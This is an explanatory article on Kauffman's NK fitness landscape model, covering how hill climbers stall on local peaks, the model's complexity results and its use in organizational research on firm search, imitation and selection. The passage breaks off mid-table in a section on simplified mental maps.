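# NK fitness landscapes, organizational search and local optima, and what they imply for AI self-improvement

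## How an NK landscape is built and where a hill climber stops

The NK model generates random problems in which many yes-or-no choices together determine a single score. N is the number of choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the model in the late 1980s to study how evolution improves organisms whose genes affect one another. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied it to organizations in 1997, and more than 70 management papers have used versions of it. Biologists and management researchers use it to study where a searcher that accepts only small improvements stops, and how good that stopping place is compared with the best one available.

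The NK model builds on a picture that the American geneticist Sewall Wright presented to an international congress of genetics in 1932. According to Gavrilets's *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, Wright wanted to explain an earlier mathematical theory in nontechnical terms. He drew the possible combinations of genes as places on a map, with the fitness of each combination as its altitude. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that higher peaks may lie across valleys (quoted in Pigliucci 2008, *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*).

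### Configurations, neighbours and peaks

In the NK model, each of N choices has two possible states, 0 and 1. For Kauffman, each choice was a gene with two variants. For a shop, one choice might be whether to open late and another whether to run its own deliveries. A configuration is one setting of all N choices, such as 011 when N is 3. There are 2^N configurations, so three choices give 8, ten give 1,024, and a hundred give about 10^30. Each configuration has a score called its fitness, which management researchers usually call performance.

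Two configurations are neighbours if the searcher can move between them in one step. In the standard model a step changes one choice, so every configuration has N neighbours. A local peak, or local optimum, is a configuration that scores higher than all its neighbours. The global peak is the highest-scoring configuration on the landscape. Local search, or hill climbing, means moving only to neighbours that score higher than the current configuration, so a hill climber stops at the first local peak it reaches, even if it is not the global peak.

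Whether a configuration is a peak depends on what the searcher can do in one step. If the searcher could change two choices at once, each configuration would have more neighbours, and some of the old peaks would have a better neighbour.

Wright's flat map is misleading because it shows only a few directions leading away from each point, while a configuration of a hundred choices has a hundred. Wright acknowledged that a true picture of the genetic case would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci objects that gene combinations cannot be arranged on a sheet so that each one borders exactly those that differ from it by one gene, which leaves the contour lines in Wright's drawing without a clear meaning. The accurate picture is a cube with one dimension for each choice. Three choices give an ordinary cube, with a configuration at each of its eight corners and an edge joining each pair of neighbours.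 On such a cube, "valley" is only a figure of speech meaning that every single step from a peak leads down.

### The formula

The fitness of a configuration is the average of N contributions, one for each choice:

F(s) = (1/N) × [f₁(s) + f₂(s) + … + f_N(s)]

Here s is the configuration, and the contribution fᵢ depends on the state of choice i and the states of K other choices. Those K + 1 choices have 2^(K+1) joint states. For each joint state, the modeller draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and enters it in a table. A whole landscape takes N × 2^(K+1) draws. For ten choices, that is 20 draws at K = 0 and 10,240 at K = 9.

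The modeller also has to decide which choices affect which. An influence matrix records this in a table with a row and a column for each choice and a mark wherever the column's choice affects the value of the row's choice. The K other choices that affect a given choice are commonly either the nearest ones in the string or a random selection, although real systems may have more orderly patterns.

Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, use random numbers because they reason that the interactions among genes are so complicated that random assignment captures their effects best. They took the idea from physicists, who use random couplings to study disordered magnetic materials called spin glasses. Researchers in both fields hope that the statistics of a typical random case will resemble those of the real one, even though no single number in the table matches a real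 value. Much of the later argument over the model concerns this assumption about the world.

Once the tables are full, the landscape stays fixed while the searcher moves. Kauffman and Johnsen later dropped this simplification by coupling the landscapes of several species, so that a frog evolving a sticky tongue changes which mutations would help a fly.

K measures how interdependent the choices are. Changing one choice redraws at random every contribution that depends on it, on average K + 1 of the N contributions, and leaves the others as they were. The correlation between the scores of two neighbours is therefore 1 − (K + 1)/N. With ten choices, it is 0.9 at K = 0, 0.5 at K = 4 and zero at K = 9. A landscape is called rugged when neighbours' scores are weakly correlated and there are many local peaks, and K controls how rugged it is.

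### A landscape with three choices

Kauffman and Johnsen give a complete example with N = 3 and K = 2, so each contribution depends on all three choices. The table shows the three contributions for each configuration, their average, and the neighbours that score higher.

| Configuration | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 | Fitness | Higher neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 001, 100 |
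| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 011 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 | none |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 001, 100, 111 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 100, 111 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | none |

The configuration 100 has contributions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.83. Changing only the third choice gives 101, whose contributions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, and the average drops to 0.40. The first two choices are in the same states as before, but they contribute less because the contribution of each also depends on the third choice.

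Two configurations, 100 and 111, score higher than all their neighbours, so both are local peaks. Configuration 100 scores 0.83, which makes it the global peak too, and its neighbours 000, 110 and 101 score 0.47, 0.63 and 0.40. Configuration 111 scores 0.70, and its neighbours 011, 101 and 110 score 0.53, 0.40 and 0.63. To get from 111 to 100, a searcher would have to change the second and third choices one at a time, and the first change would lower its score to 0.40 or 0.63, depending on which choice it changed first. A hill climber would not make either change, so it stops at 111.

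A climber that starts at 011 has a score of 0.53. Its only better neighbour is 111, which scores 0.70, so it moves there and stops. Choosing its steps more carefully would not help, because it never has more than one uphill move.

From 010, all three neighbours improve on its value of 0.43, and the peak a climber reaches depends on its route. If it tries changing the third choice first and accepts the improvement, it moves to 011 and then to 111, the lower peak. If it compares all three neighbours and takes the best, it moves to 110 and then to 100, the global peak. A first step to 000 can lead to either peak, directly to 100 or through 001 and 011 to 111. A climber that picks at random among better neighbours ends at 111 two times out of three.

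A climber that always moves to the best neighbour reaches the global peak from five of the eight possible starting points. A climber that starts at a random point and picks neighbours at random, never accepting a step that lowers fitness, gets there only one time in three, even on a landscape this small.

### No interdependence: K = 0

At K = 0, each choice has a better state regardless of the others. A climber can correct the wrong choices in any order and always ends at the same configuration, so the landscape has exactly one peak. About half the choices in a random starting configuration are already right, so the climb takes about N/2 steps, and each step leaves one fewer improving change. The slope is gentle because changing a single choice alters the average by at most 1/N.

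Each contribution at this peak is the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3, so the peak's expected height is also 2/3, or about 0.67. For N = 10, a climber reaches the only peak among 1,024 configurations in about five steps.

### Full interdependence: K = N − 1

At the other extreme, every contribution depends on every choice. Changing one choice gives all N contributions new values, so a configuration's score can't be used to predict the scores of neighboring configurations.

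Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out what follows. A configuration is a local peak if it beats its N neighbours, that is, if it has the highest of N + 1 unrelated random scores. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1). With 2^N configurations, the expected number of local peaks is

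2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 3 the formula gives an expected two peaks, which happens to match the table above. For N = 10 it gives 1,024/11, or about 93. If the searcher could change up to two choices in a step, each configuration would have 55 neighbours instead of ten, and the expected number of peaks would fall to about 18. But for any fixed limit on changes per step, the expected number still grows almost as fast as 2^N.

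Because there are so many peaks, walks are short. A climber that moves to a randomly chosen better neighbour lands, on average, halfway between its present rank and the top of the ranking. If every step were exactly average, each would halve the number of better neighbours, and the walk would end after about log₂ N steps, when fewer than one was left. Kauffman and Levin point out that this overestimates the length, because a lucky step can use up most of the remaining ascent at once. Each step multiplies the share of configurations still above the climber by a random fraction between 0 and 1, whose geometric mean is 1/e, or about 0.37. The corrected length is therefore about ln N, the natural logarithm of N.

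For N = 10, ln N is 2.3, so a typical climber takes two or three steps before it stops. For N = 10,000 it takes about nine, compared with about 5,000 on a K = 0 landscape of the same size.

Where a climber stops also depends on how it chooses each step. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, compare several climbers on fully random landscapes. A greedy climber, which always takes the best neighbour, stops after an average of e − 1, or about 1.72, steps, however large N becomes. A "reluctant" climber, which always takes the smallest improvement, lasts about N/2 steps but ends lower. With a hundred choices, the greedy climber stops on average within the top 0.4 per cent of all configurations, a climber that picks among improvements at random within the top 0.6 per cent, and the reluctant climber at about the top 1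 per cent, which is no better than a local peak chosen at random.

A climber can also reach only a small fraction of the peaks. Kauffman and Levin get an upper estimate of the number reachable from the worst configuration by multiplying the number of uphill moves available at each step. With 64 choices, the product is 64 × 32 × 16 × 8 × 4 × 2, or about two million. The landscape has roughly 3 × 10^17 peaks, so nearly all of them, very probably including the highest, cannot be reached by climbing from that start.

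Kauffman and Levin found a possible example of such short walks in the immune system. Cells that make antibodies against an infection mutate the stretch of DNA that shapes the binding site, and the cells whose antibodies bind better multiply. The stretch has about 1,000 one-mutation neighbours, so the walk should take at most about ten steps by the halving argument, or about seven by the natural logarithm. The available studies reported six to eight. The agreement is good, but it rests on a single number, and the starting antibodies were already better than average, which ought to shorten the walk. Landscapes with some correlation between neighbours could also give a similar figure.

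Exact results are scarce for values of K between the extremes. Nowak and Krug collect the known growth rates for the version in which interacting choices sit next to each other in the string. At K = 1, each additional choice multiplies the expected number of peaks by 1.12 to 1.15, depending on the distribution of the random numbers. At K = 2, the factor is about 1.22 for one common distribution. At N = 100, a factor of 1.22 gives some 500 million expected peaks, so a climber can get stuck even when interdependence is far from full.

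### Why peaks sink as N and K grow

Kauffman argued that most peaks are not high, at least when N and K rise together, which makes the number of peaks matter more. At K = N − 1, the scores of typical local peaks fall towards 0.5, the average score of all configurations, as N increases. Kauffman and Johnsen call this a complexity catastrophe.

When K = N − 1, peaks get lower as N grows because the spread of scores shrinks faster than the extra neighbours can offset. Each score is an average of N random numbers, and these averages cluster more tightly around the mean as N grows. Their standard deviation is about 0.29/√N, which is 0.09 for ten choices, 0.03 for a hundred and 0.009 for a thousand. A larger N also gives the climber more neighbours, so a peak is the best of more draws. But the best of 1,001 draws is only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.6 for the best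 of 11. A typical peak therefore scores about 0.64 for N = 10, 0.57 for N = 100 and 0.53 for N = 1,000. On a K = 0 landscape, the peak stays at 0.67 for every N.

Conflicting constraints among the choices make climbing difficult. With K = 0, a climber can set each choice to its best value and leave it there. With K = N − 1, any change that improves one contribution also replaces all the others with new random values, so it often undoes earlier gains. As the number of contributions grows, changes that noticeably improve them on balance become rarer.

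A local peak on a large random landscape still ranks in roughly the top 1/N of all configurations, although the difference in fitness between such a configuration and an average one has shrunk. The global peak stays at about 0.8 however large N becomes, because it is the best of 2^N draws, while a local peak is the best of only N + 1. That is well above the 0.67 peak of the landscape without interactions. In this model, interdependence creates better configurations than independence does, but it also makes a hill climber very unlikely to find them.

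Kauffman and Levin also tested whether fitness declines with size in simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. In each generation, they rewired half the connections in all but the best network of a small population, then kept whichever network came closest to a target pattern. After 100 generations, average fitness was 0.88 for networks of 20 genes, 0.77 for networks of 50 and 0.67 for networks of 100. Fitness fell with size, as the theory predicts, but rewiring half the connections is a long jump, a change to many choices at once, so the result provides little evidence about one-step climbing.

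Kauffman and Levin themselves said that the complexity catastrophe is not universal. It needs a fitness measure that is normalized in some way, such as the division by N in the formula, and a distribution of scores whose upper tail thins out quickly as N grows. Without the division, a typical peak's lead over the average configuration would increase with N. The catastrophe also needs K to grow with N. If K stays at 2 while N grows from ten to a thousand, each contribution still depends on only two others, and there is no reason for the average peak height to fall towards 0.5. In *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) showed that the decline is an inevitable consequence of the model's mathematical assumptions, not of evolution, and that relaxing any one of those assumptions gives a model that behaves differently.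 The fall in peak height is therefore a less robust result than the growth in the number of peaks, and should be treated with caution when the model is applied to firms or software.

### What no search method can do quickly

A more sophisticated method than hill climbing might find the global peak. With ten choices, a computer can score all 1,024 configurations. With a hundred, scoring every configuration would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second, so the method would have to exploit the structure of the landscape.

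Weinberger (1996), in *NP Completeness of Kauffman's N-k Model, A Tuneable Rugged Fitness Landscape*, showed that the difficulty of finding the global peak depends on which choices interact. If each choice depends only on the K choices next to it in the string, and K stays fixed, an efficient algorithm can compute the global peak. If the K choices can be anywhere in the string, even deciding whether the global peak is higher than a given value is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete question, but a method that found answers quickly in every case would also solve thousands of other notoriously hard problems, and nobody has such a method.

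Finding the global peak is NP-complete for K ≥ 2, according to *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011), which credits proofs by Weinberger and by Wright and colleagues in 2000 (a different Wright from the geneticist). The proofs translate a standard logic problem, whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a given list of conditions, into the search for a global peak. For K below 2, the problem is easy. At K = 0, one can set each choice separately. At K = 1, each choice adds only one link to another, so the linked choices form clusters with at most one loop each, and a computer can work through each cluster from its outer branches inwards.

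NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and it concerns only finding the global peak. As far as anyone knows, no fast method works on every landscape with K = 2, but many particular landscapes may be easy. Most users of the model assumed that a climber would at least reach some local peak soon, as it does on the random landscapes above.

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that even a local peak can be out of reach in feasible time. The proof shows that the NK model with K ≥ 2 is among the hardest problems in PLS, the class of problems of finding a solution that no neighbour beats. It follows, without further assumptions, that some NK landscapes have starting points from which the length of every uphill path to a peak grows exponentially with N. If some problems in PLS have no fast solution, as is generally believed, then no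 procedure, known or yet to be invented, can reach a local peak in feasible time on every landscape with K = 2, even if it sometimes goes downhill.

Kaznatcheev published a fuller version in the journal *Genetics* in 2019. The University of Oxford wrote in *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* that these hard landscapes turn the mountain into a maze.

The difficulty here differs from the one in the three-choice example. A climber on a fully random landscape stops too early because peaks are so common, whereas on one of Kaznatcheev's landscapes it keeps finding improvements for longer than any feasible search could last. Random draws are unlikely to produce the careful arrangement of contributions that such landscapes need, so the theorem does not imply that a typical search will behave this way. For biologists, such a long climb need not be a problem. *Representing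 fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) connects it with open-ended evolution, in which a population keeps adapting without ever settling on a peak, and proposes looking for the networks of interacting genes that would make this possible.

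## The case that interdependence traps organizations on local peaks

Management researchers have mostly used the NK model to ask why firms stop improving too early. An organization's practices affect one another's value, and managers can usually judge and carry out only small changes. The argument is that firms therefore climb to a local peak and stay there, even if a very different arrangement would be much better.

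Xie and Zhang (2016), in *Tutorial on NK model*, illustrate the problem with a firm that chooses whether to invest a little or a lot in information technology, and whether to invest internally or externally. Suppose that high external investment gives the best results and low internal investment the second best. A firm with low internal investment does worse if it only spends more or only switches to external investment, so it has to make both changes at once to improve.

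In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) argue that when many choices interact, local adaptation and selection drive firms to the closest local peak, "which may be very far from optimality". They are challenging a well-known argument, which they trace to the economist Milton Friedman, that economists can treat firms as if they optimized because competition removes the ones that do not. If Marengo and colleagues are right, long survival in a competitive market is weak evidence that a firm is well organized.

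### How Levinthal turned the model into one of organizations

*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) keeps Kauffman's formula but applies it to organizations. A configuration is an organizational form, meaning the full set of an organization's attributes, and fitness is its performance. A step changes one attribute, and K measures how tightly the attributes are coupled. *Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) gives the example of a laptop maker, for which the value of a given laptop weight depends on the screen size and on whether the firm sells to consumers or businesses.

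Levinthal also put a population of organizations on the landscape, where their survival depended on performance. The figures below come from Xie and Zhang, who rebuilt a simplified version of his experiments. They used 100 organizations with ten attributes each, which allows 1,024 possible forms, and set K at 0, 1 and 5. Each simulation lasted 50 periods, and they averaged most results over 100 runs.

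In each period, an organization searches locally. In some experiments, an organization with no better neighbour can also try a long jump, in which it draws a distant form at random and adopts that form if it scores higher.

An organization's chance of surviving a period is its fitness divided by the highest fitness in the population, so one that scores 0.60 when the best scores 0.75 has an 80 per cent chance. In the experiment on selection alone, each organization that fails is replaced by a newcomer that either copies an existing organization, usually one of the better performers, or takes a random form. Copying is more common when average fitness is close to the highest. If the average is 0.675 and the highest is 0.75, newcomers copy nine times out of ten.

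### Founding forms and the effect of selection

The 100 organizations started with about 95 different forms and, using only local search, had all stopped changing by about period 10. At K = 0, they all ended with the same form. An average of 3.9 forms remained at K = 1, and 29.4 at K = 5. Bisilkas repeated the experiment in a conference paper also called *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, and the results closely matched Levinthal's charts.

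Levinthal concluded that an organization's form at founding has a lasting effect when the landscape has several peaks, because the starting point influences which peak the organization finds. Firms that face the same market and follow the same search rule can therefore stay different indefinitely.

An organization's founding form only partly determines where it ends up. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting forms from which local search leads to it. In one run at K = 1, Xie and Zhang found that higher peaks drew more organizations than lower ones, so firms with different beginnings often arrived at the same good form. In another experiment, all 100 organizations started with the same form and could make long jumps. The number of forms rose sharply as nearly half of the organizations found attractive forms, mostly by jumping, and then fell as local search brought them to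 the peaks. More forms remained at K = 5 than at K = 1. Levinthal compared this sequence to the history of an industry in which early firms resemble one another, a burst of new ideas makes them diverge, and a few standard designs then win out.

Marengo and colleagues observed the same early stop in a simulation with 12 choices. When each choice depended on seven others, agents that accepted only improvements soon got stuck, while agents that occasionally accepted a loss kept improving slowly. The researchers also counted how often a worse neighbour had a neighbour of its own that was better than the starting form. This frequency rose linearly with interdependence, so a firm that rejects every harmful change misses more opportunities to improve when its practices are tightly coupled.

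To isolate selection, Xie and Zhang ran an experiment in which organizations could not search. The population still moved towards a single form, though more slowly than under local search. K made little difference, as one would expect, because an organization's survival depends on its own score and not on its neighbours' scores.

Selection can spread a good form through the population, but it cannot create one that no organization has tried. The initial 95 forms include the best of the 1,024 possible forms in only about one run in eleven, although newcomers with random forms improve the odds a little. When organizations also search, selection tends to remove those that have reached lower peaks. The survivors share fewer and better forms, but the best of these may still be well below the global peak.

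In this model, firms affect one another's survival but not the value of one another's forms. Bisilkas modified it so that a form lost value when rivals adopted similar ones. Firms could then gain by moving to a form with less potential but fewer close competitors, and the population ended up more varied. A firm may therefore find it easier to leave a local peak of the standard model once rivals crowd onto it.

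### When the environment changes

Xie and Zhang next changed the landscape halfway through the simulation, in period 25, by altering the contribution of one attribute. Organizations could search locally and make long jumps, and the simulation did not replace those that failed. All organizations survived at K = 0, and organizations disappeared faster at higher values of K. Levinthal had also found that tightly coupled organizations fail at high rates in changing environments.

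At K = 0, the altered contribution depends on a single attribute, so an organization on the old peak is at most one step from the new one. At K = 5, the altered contribution depends on six attributes. Changing any of them redraws that contribution, but also an average of five others that earlier search had improved. An organization may therefore have to change many attributes to adapt to a small change in its environment.

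Levinthal found that successful reorientations, which are long jumps in the model, were strongly associated with survival among tightly coupled organizations. Loosely coupled organizations did not need them because they could adapt in small steps. Part of the association is true by construction, since a successful jump raises fitness and fitness determines survival. The difference between the two kinds of organization is more informative, because it means that tightly coupled organizations depend on a move that usually fails. For example, if an organization already has the 50th best of the 1,024 forms, a random jump finds a better one only about one time in 21.

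The survival rates in the replication probably overstate the effect of the change itself. By period 25, all surviving organizations at K = 0 stand on the same peak, so they score equally well and selection removes none of them. At K = 5, they stand on peaks of different heights. An organization stuck at 0.65 when the best scores 0.75 has an 87 per cent chance of surviving each period, so about half of such organizations would disappear within five periods even without a change. Comparing each result with a run at the same K but without the change would separate the effect of the change from that of ordinary selection.

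Loose coupling also helps less when managers misjudge the effects of their decisions. In another experiment, Xie and Zhang added an error of up to 0.025 for each attribute that a move would change. Some organizations then failed even at low K, while those at high K were less affected because neighbours on rugged landscapes differ more in fitness. With ten attributes, the average difference is about 0.03 at K = 0 and about 0.08 at K = 5. An error of 0.025 can therefore easily hide an improvement on the smooth landscape, but does so less often on the rugged one.

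Levinthal and Posen also cite Sorenson's 2003 field study of computer workstation makers, in which interdependence reduced performance and increased failure, except in the fastest-changing markets. This conflicts with a simple reading of Levinthal's result, which would predict the most harm in those markets.

### Why copying the leader can fail

A firm stuck on a low peak might stop searching and copy a more successful rival. Rivkin (2000) asked in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* whether complexity alone could prevent this. The model leaves out the barriers that strategy researchers usually study, such as a rival's scarce resources or threats of retaliation. Because finding the best strategy is NP-complete, an imitator cannot count on calculating it and must search by simple rules or learn from the leader.

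Rivkin found that as complexity increases, firms that climb by small improvements soon get stuck on low peaks, and small errors greatly reduce the performance of firms that try to copy a high performer's whole strategy.

The three-choice landscape from Kauffman and Johnsen shows how this can happen. The leader has the best configuration, 100, which scores 0.83. An imitator that copies two choices correctly and gets the third wrong lands on one of three neighbouring configurations, which score 0.50 on average. The average for all eight configurations is about 0.56, so the imitator would probably have done better by picking one at random.

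The imitator can still climb from its flawed copy. If each of the three errors is equally likely and the imitator picks at random among better neighbours, it has a 44 per cent chance of reaching the leader's configuration, 100, and otherwise stops at the lower peak, 111. A climber with a random start reaches 100 only a third of the time, so the flawed copy is a somewhat better starting point, even though it performs badly at first.

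The size of the penalty on larger landscapes follows from the formula. A contribution keeps its value only if the imitator correctly copies all K + 1 choices on which it depends. After one error, the imitator keeps on average no more than 1 − (K + 1)/N of the leader's advantage over a typical configuration. This share equals the correlation between the scores of neighbouring configurations.

With ten choices and K = 4, an imitator loses at least half of the advantage by making one error and nearly four-fifths by making two. At K = 9, a single error eliminates the whole advantage. At K = 0, one error lowers the expected score only from 0.67 to 0.63, and the imitator can correct it in one step.

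Errors also become harder to avoid as a strategy involves more choices. An imitator that gets each choice right 95 per cent of the time copies ten choices perfectly in 60 per cent of attempts, but a hundred choices in 0.6 per cent.

Rivkin uses these results to explain why some winning strategies remain unmatched even though anyone can study them, and why certain bundles of good practices spread slowly. The results also suggest why a rival may adopt many critical elements of a leader's strategy and still earn less, because if the elements are valuable mainly in combination, most of them may be worth little without the rest.

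Jain and Kogut (2014) dispute the prediction that imitators need an exact copy in *Memory and Organizational Evolvability in a Neutral Landscape*. They draw on the neutral theory of evolution, in which the great majority of mutations have no effect on fitness. If many differences between firms are equally harmless, an imitator can get them wrong without performing worse. The standard NK model practically rules this out, because changing any choice replaces some of the random numbers that make up the score. The large loss in performance from small copying errors therefore depends partly on how the modeller assigns those numbers.

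### Whether competition removes the right firms

Even if firms cannot reach the best form by climbing or copying, competition might improve the population by eliminating firms on low peaks. Levinthal and Posen tested this with a larger version of the model. Each firm makes 20 choices, divided into two groups of ten that could represent research and marketing. Each choice depends on five others in its own group and an average of two in the other. In each simulation, 200 firms start from random configurations and make two attempts to improve in each of 100 periods.

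After each period, a firm's chance of survival depends on its performance relative to the best firm's. Over the 100 periods, weak selection removes about half of the firms and strong selection removes about 95 per cent, and no new firms enter.

Competition in this model can remove the wrong firms because it acts while they are still climbing. A firm that accepts only improvements will finish at least as high as it is now, but its current performance doesn't show how much higher it will go. The leader in period 15 may be near the top of a low peak, while a weaker firm may have just started up a high one. Among firms that could judge a change before adopting it, the correlation between performance in period 15 and in period 100 was 0.52, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation in final performance unexplained. Among firms that had to adopt a change to learn its effect, the correlation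 was only 0.36.

If ten of the 200 firms survived, for instance, Levinthal and Posen counted a survivor as an error if it was not among the ten firms that would have performed best in the long run. The table gives the error rates under strong selection for four ways of searching.

| Search strategy | How the firm searches | Survivors outside the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Adopts a change to see its effect, and reverses it in the next period if performance fell | 71% |
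| Integrated | Judges each change in advance by its effect on the whole firm | 65% |
| Parallel | Two departments search at the same time, each judging changes by its own results | 66% |
| Sequential | One department searches alone until period 30, after which both do | 77% |

Without selection, firms using any of the four strategies reach the same average performance of 0.69. The sequential strategy leads to the most errors because the second department starts making changes in period 30, and these make much of the first department's learning obsolete. By then, competition has already removed many firms based on their early results.

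An error rate of 71 per cent is better than chance, because picking about ten survivors at random from 200 firms would produce errors about 95 per cent of the time. Under weak selection, 41 of the 102 surviving baseline firms (about 40 per cent) were errors, compared with about 49 per cent by chance. Competition in the model favours better firms, but it also eliminates many that would have overtaken the survivors.

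When Levinthal and Posen based strong selection on 20 periods of past performance as well as the current one, the error rate rose by 4 to 9 per cent in relative terms for the integrated, parallel and sequential strategies. Older results come from lower on the climb, so they are a worse guide to the peak than the latest result. Only the baseline firms became slightly easier to judge, because a longer record smoothed out their failed experiments.

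Levinthal and Posen also tried a single round of selection in period 15, which they compared to a venture capitalist deciding early which companies to fund. Error rates rose under every strategy, but most for sequential firms, whose early results predicted their later performance least well.

Competition also favoured firms that improved steadily. When integrated and baseline firms competed under strong selection, integrated firms made up 63 per cent of the survivors, and the top performer was an integrated firm nearly 80 per cent of the time. The two groups would have done equally well if all had survived. Levinthal and Posen infer that a firm with poor prospects may benefit from riskier search, because erratic results make its weakness harder to see.

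These findings are stronger evidence that competition often removes the wrong firms than that this does much damage. After strong selection, survivors' average performance differed by less than 0.01 between the best and worst strategies. The environment was also stable throughout.

The absence of new entrants matters even more to whether turnover can free a population from low peaks. Newcomers that copy existing firms mostly end up on peaks that others have already found, but those with different forms start new climbs, and some may reach higher peaks. The outcome therefore depends on how varied the newcomers are and whether they survive long enough to finish climbing.

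The same difficulty can arise inside a single firm. Levinthal and Marino (2013), in *Three Facets of Organizational Adaptation*, argue that organizations adapt partly by selecting among their own routines. A manager who drops a new routine after a disappointing start may never learn that, with practice, it would have become better than the old one.

### Local peaks and competency traps

Organizational researchers call this last problem a competency trap, which Barbara Levitt and James March described in their 1988 review *Organizational Learning*. The organization stays with an inferior practice because experience has made it good at that practice, and it has too little experience with a better one to benefit from switching.

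Suppose warehouse workers process 60 orders an hour with software they know well. With new software they would process only 50 an hour in the first week, but 80 after six months. A manager who judges the new software by its first week will keep the old software. Nothing else in the warehouse has to change for the new software to work, so the trap can exist without interdependence among choices.

Local peaks do not depend on experience, so a firm can be on one from the day it is founded. In the standard NK model, repetition does not improve performance, and an organization that has held a form for 50 periods scores the same as one that has just adopted it. Competency traps depend on improvement through repetition, so they cannot explain Levinthal's results.

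A longer trial can sometimes help a manager tell whether a new method does worse because people lack skill with it or because it clashes with the rest of the organization. If people lack skill, results improve with practice and the new method eventually overtakes the old one. If the method clashes, it will still do worse after everyone has mastered it, and the manager then has to change several practices together.

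The two problems reinforce each other when an organization stays on a local peak long enough to become skilled at that combination of practices. In the three-choice example, an organization at 111 scores 0.70. Interdependence rules out reaching 100, which scores 0.83, one step at a time, but the organization could still gain by jumping straight there. If practice raises its score at 111 by 0.15, to 0.85, the jump looks like a loss, even though the same amount of practice at 100 would raise its score there to 0.98.

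The strength of this effect depends on whether skills carry over. If workers are just as good at their jobs after the jump, experience raises the score of both configurations equally, and 100 remains the better choice. If their skills are useful only in the old arrangement, changing many practices at once wastes more of what they have learned than changing one. This hurts tightly coupled organizations more, because changing many practices at once may be their only way to a higher peak.

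## The case that organizations can search beyond a local peak

A hill climber gets stuck on a local peak because it tries only small changes and rejects any that lower its fitness. Managers can also change many practices at once, form a rough picture of a market before they act, reorganize their departments, or learn from other firms. Researchers have simulated all of these, mostly on NK landscapes, and found that each can take a firm to higher peaks than local search does. The costs are harder to judge because the simulations often leave them out.

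### Long jumps

The most direct way off a local peak is a long jump to a random configuration, which Levinthal's organizations could try when no neighbouring configuration was better. Because a jump can reach any configuration, an organization that keeps trying them can't stay stuck on a local peak forever, but improvements soon become rare.

If each jump is an independent random draw, the next one after t tries beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/(t + 1), because each of the t + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Counting the first try as a record, the expected number of records in t tries is therefore

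1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≈ ln t + 0.58

The expected number of records is about 7.5 in 1,000 tries and 14.4 in a million, so searching a thousand times as much roughly doubles the number of records. A company that could test one entirely new way of working each year would expect between three and four records in 20 years, including its first attempt.

The gains in height are also small. On a fully random landscape with a hundred choices, the best of 1,000 random configurations scores about 0.59 and the best of a million about 0.64, while the global peak is about 0.8.

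Kauffman and Levin had reached a similar conclusion in 1987 by a different argument. Each successful jump, like each step of a random climb, lands on average halfway between the current rank and the top, so the expected wait for the next improvement doubles. The number of improvements should grow as log₂ of the number of tries, or about 10 improvements in 1,000 tries and 20 in a million. These figures, like their first estimate of the length of a climb, are too high because they ignore lucky jumps. Allowing for luck replaces log₂ with the natural logarithm and reduces the growth by about 30 per cent.

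They tested the idea on the travelling salesman problem, searching for the shortest route through 100 cities. In each round, a program shuffled the best route so far and kept the new one if it was shorter. Each doubling of the number of rounds produced about 0.8 further improvements. Their formula predicts 1, and the record law predicts 0.69.

If the jumps are long enough, the slowdown does not depend on how rugged the landscape is. Kauffman and Levin compare long jumps to travel in the Alps, where a point one metre away has nearly the same altitude but a point 50 kilometres away could be at almost any height. A searcher that jumps that far gets no benefit from the hill it is on. In the travelling salesman tests, a program that made two or three swaps of cities at a time kept finding improvements after a program that made single swaps had stopped. Improvements came more slowly with four swaps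 than with three.

Kauffman and Levin therefore expect a searcher that mixes short and long steps to go through three stages. Long jumps work best at the start, when half of all configurations are better than the present one and distant ones offer the largest gains. Once long jumps rarely bring an improvement, small steps up the nearest hill work better. After the searcher reaches the top, it has to wait for a jump that lands on the side of a higher hill, which it can then climb. For a firm, this would mean that radical change is more promising when performance is poor than when it is good.

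The organizations in Levinthal's model see the score of a distant form before they adopt it, and a failed jump does them no harm. A real firm might have to hire people, sign leases and lose customers to find out that a new form is worse. When each try is that expensive, a method that needs hundreds of them is little use without some guidance on where to jump.

### Simplified mental models

In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) gave simulated firms a crude map of the landscape. The map covers only a few of the N choices and shows, for each combination of them, the average score of all configurations that share that combination. A firm picks the most promising combination and then climbs by local search from there. Gavetti and Levinthal found that even very simplified maps are a powerful guide early in the search.

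The three-choice landscape from Kauffman and Johnsen shows how a map can help or hurt a firm. The table gives the results for maps that include only one choice. The firm fixes that choice at the state with the higher average, starts the other two at random, and picks at random among better neighbours.

| Choice on the map | Average score at 0 | Average score at 1 | State the firm picks | Chance of reaching the global peak |
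|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1 | 0% |
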